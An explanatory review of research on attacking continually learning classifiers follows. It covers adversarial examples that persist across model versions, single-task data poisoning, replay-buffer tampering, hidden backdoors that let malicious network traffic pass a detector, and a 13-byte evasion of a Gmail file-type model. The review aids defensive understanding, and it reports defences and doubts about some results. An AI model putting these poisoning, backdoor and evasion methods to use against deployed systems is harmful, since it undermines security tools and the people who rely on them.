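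Adversarial training could make an old version of a model more useful to an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones, though it compared separate models, not successive versions of the same model.

### Why targeted examples fade

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this result in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*. They found that existing attacks lost most of their effect after a model had learned about 30 new classes, even with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

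The difference lies mainly in the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues studied targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a score of 2 for cat and 0 for truck, and an attack changes these to 0.5 and 1.5, so the model labels the picture "truck". After an update that adds foxes, the unaltered picture scores 1.5 for cat, −1 for truck and 0.8 for fox. The old attack now lowers the cat score by 1 and raises the truck score by 1, giving 0.5 for cat, 0 for truck and 0.8 for fox. The model labels the picture "fox", so the targeted attack has failed, although any wrong label would be enough for an untargeted attack.

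Forgetting makes targeted attacks harder and untargeted attacks easier. A model that has forgotten trucks rarely predicts "truck", whatever the attacker does, but it makes more mistakes of other kinds. With plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, every targeted attack in the study had an average success rate below 10%. Liu and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because a large enough change misleads the updated models anyway. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible.

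Liu and colleagues also designed a longer-lasting attack, SAE, which adds the same change to every image. The attacker has the first version of the model, the names of all the classes the model will ever learn, public images of other classes, and CLIP, but does not have the training data or know how the developer updates the model. SAE uses CLIP to make altered images resemble the target class in general, not only as the first version recognises it.

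Averaged over all ten versions of the model, SAE succeeded 50.1% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The best earlier attack reached 32.5% and 20.8%. These averages include the first version, which the attacker already has. Success also varied widely with the target, averaging 87% for bicycles and 18% for clouds on CIFAR-100 over five training methods.

Of four defences tested, adversarial training preserved the most clean accuracy. It lowered SAE's success rate from 71.0% to 41.3% with iCaRL and from 62.4% to 51.3% with another method, Foster, but clean accuracy still fell by 13 to 14 points.

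### Damage to old knowledge and to new learning

An attacker who can alter training data can make a model forget what it has learned or prevent it from learning in the first place. For example, if a model recognises 80% of birds right after learning them but 30% at the end of training, it has forgotten them. If it never recognised more than 30%, something blocked the learning. Final accuracy is the same in both cases, so testers also have to measure accuracy right after each task.

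Early work focused on forgetting. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) showed, on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, that making 1% of the data in later tasks malicious sharply reduced accuracy on an earlier task.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of damage in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. Their attacker controls the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. Such an attacker is plausible when a single supplier provides all the data for a small update. A small dataset gives each supplier a lot of influence, as with a poisoned support set in few-shot learning.

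The attack only degrades image quality and leaves the labels correct. In one test on Split CIFAR-10, the attacker blurred the images of one of the two classes in the third task, against a model that used distillation and stored no images. At the end of training, the model's accuracy was 43.8% on earlier tasks and 50.2% on later tasks, compared with 62.3% and 63.9% without the attack. When a model trained on all the classes at once, the same blurred images did not lower its accuracy on the other classes.

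Stronger protection of old knowledge shifted the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. Raising the distillation weight tenfold more than doubled the loss on earlier tasks and reduced the loss on later tasks by about 40%.

A buffer of 2,000 clean images almost entirely prevented damage to other tasks. But the test guaranteed that all the earlier images in the buffer were clean, which Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic.

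They also tested a defence for models without a buffer. It saves the model before each task and measures how much the network's internal features change during training. If the features change more than they did on a task known to be clean, the defence restores the saved model and skips the task. It caught 80% of attacks that degraded every class in a task and 60% of those that degraded half the classes, and wrongly rejected about 2% of clean tasks. Restoring the saved model protects old knowledge, but the model doesn't learn the classes in the skipped task.

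### Tampering with replay

A replay buffer protects old knowledge only if the stored examples and the way the system selects them are trustworthy. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who controls only which stored examples are replayed. The insider can read the stored labels and a log of the model's loss on each image, but cannot change the images, the labels or the model. The insider must also keep the number of replayed images the same, and an auditor checks that the mix of classes stays close to normal. In one version, at most 10% of the replayed images may move from one class to another.

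The table gives results for ER-ACE, usually the most resistant of the four replay methods tested, under the harder-to-detect version of the attack. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Forgetting, no attack | Forgetting, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 34.2% | 15.2 points | 56.9 points |
| CORe50 (household objects) | 68.7% | 36.0% | 24.5 points | 75.7 points |
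| Split CIFAR-100 | 44.2% | 23.3% | 21.3 points | 65.6 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.5% | 13.1% | 15.7 points | 45.1 points |

Accuracy fell by almost half on every dataset, but it is doubtful that the attack worked as intended, by replaying some classes more often and others less. With 50 replayed images per step, swapping one for an image of another class would use a fifth of the 10% allowance. But on CIFAR-10, the reported use was at most 4% in 95% of steps, so the class mix hardly changed.

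The attack also prioritizes high-loss images within each class. But when Sharshar and colleagues prioritized images this way without deliberately changing the class mix, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6%. The size of the effect therefore needs independent confirmation.

Sharshar and colleagues tested whether audits would detect the attack but did not test a defence. They suggest keeping tamper-proof records of which images the system selects. Methods that store no examples, such as double gradient projection, are not exposed to this attack.

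An attacker who can also alter the stored examples can do more harm. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, using a system that detects malicious network traffic and learns new kinds of intrusion in four stages. When every stored label was wrong, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as with no stored examples.

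Unlike a collapse of this kind, a backdoor is hard to notice. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears. Here it made the detector treat malicious traffic as harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, even though an estimated 95% to 100% of the malicious traffic with the pattern got through in six of nine tests. A flaw in the calculation pushed the other three estimates above 100%, which is impossible.

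A score that weighted all classes equally was a clearer warning sign, falling from 0.996 to as low as 0.893. Ariffin and colleagues recommend checking the buffer's contents regularly but did not test any defence.

Further training can remove a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors stopped working as models learned later tasks, and introduced a type designed to survive that training.

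### Blocking later learning

*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) examines attacks meant to keep a model from learning a class the attacker chooses in advance. It describes damage to later learning as unstudied, but Pawlak and colleagues had measured it a year earlier. Kluss and Bunzel's addition is the targeting of a specific class.

The experiments tested six attacks in 4,480 simulations on MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, half of them unattacked runs for comparison. Each training stage added one class. The three learning algorithms were iCaRL and ER-ACE, which replay stored images, and DER, which adds a new feature extractor at each stage and freezes the old ones.

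Every attack requires the attacker to control the data of one stage and know a label from another. Two attacks pair images with the wrong labels throughout a stage and require no knowledge of the model. The other four alter images slightly to move their features towards another class (attraction) or away from it (repulsion). These four require the model and its learning algorithm, or a good approximation of them.

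The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10. The target is the class that the attacker wants to block.

| Attack | Data altered | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | An earlier stage | Down by up to 40 points |
| Image exchange | An earlier stage | Partly lower for iCaRL and ER-ACE, not for DER |
| Attraction, same stage | The target's own stage | Near zero |
| Repulsion, same stage | The target's own stage | Near zero, with one exception |
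| Attraction, earlier stage | An earlier stage | Mixed; higher in five of eight cases for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, earlier stage | An earlier stage | Mixed; down by up to 10 points, but sometimes higher |

The near-zero results come from ordinary data poisoning, because the attacker alters the images from which the model learns the class. The more worrying possibility is that harmless-looking changes at one stage could keep the model from learning a later class whose own data are clean. The last two rows report tests of this, and the effects were weak and inconsistent.

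Wrong labels at an earlier stage were much more effective. On MNIST, tested only with iCaRL, label exchange lowered accuracy on the target class by up to 62 points. Image exchange lowered it by up to 60 points and, on CIFAR-10, also increased forgetting by up to about 25 points.

However, these two attacks replace a whole stage and should be easy to spot. Label exchange gives images the label of a class that the model isn't due to learn yet, and Kluss and Bunzel had to work around their software's automatic checks to run it. They did not test any defence.

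### How far the results apply to deployed systems

The image benchmarks show that these kinds of damage are possible, but their percentages are a poor guide to deployed systems. When a training stage contains only one class, an attacker can control everything the model learns about that class. Mixing data from many suppliers gives each one less control, and Pawlak and colleagues found that their attack was much weaker when it degraded 80% of a class's images instead of all of them. Developers who keep all their data can also retrain from scratch instead of relying on a small buffer.

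The evidence that attackers benefit from old versions is stronger because it also comes from larger systems. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), adversarial patches made for one version of a driving model still worked on a version with a different architecture and on a fine-tuned copy of that version.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that Gmail used to identify an attachment's type and choose a malware scanner for it. Google had published the model with its weights, so an attacker could study an exact copy. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to fool the model in 90% of cases while keeping the file usable.

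The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on similar data, with a different random seed. With ten changed bytes, attacks built on one such model fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the exact model. But an attacker who trained several substitute models could recover much of the lost success rate, so replacing a published model with a retrained one gives only partial protection.

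Gmail has since deployed a stronger defence that Nasr and colleagues developed. An attacker with large resources needs to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.
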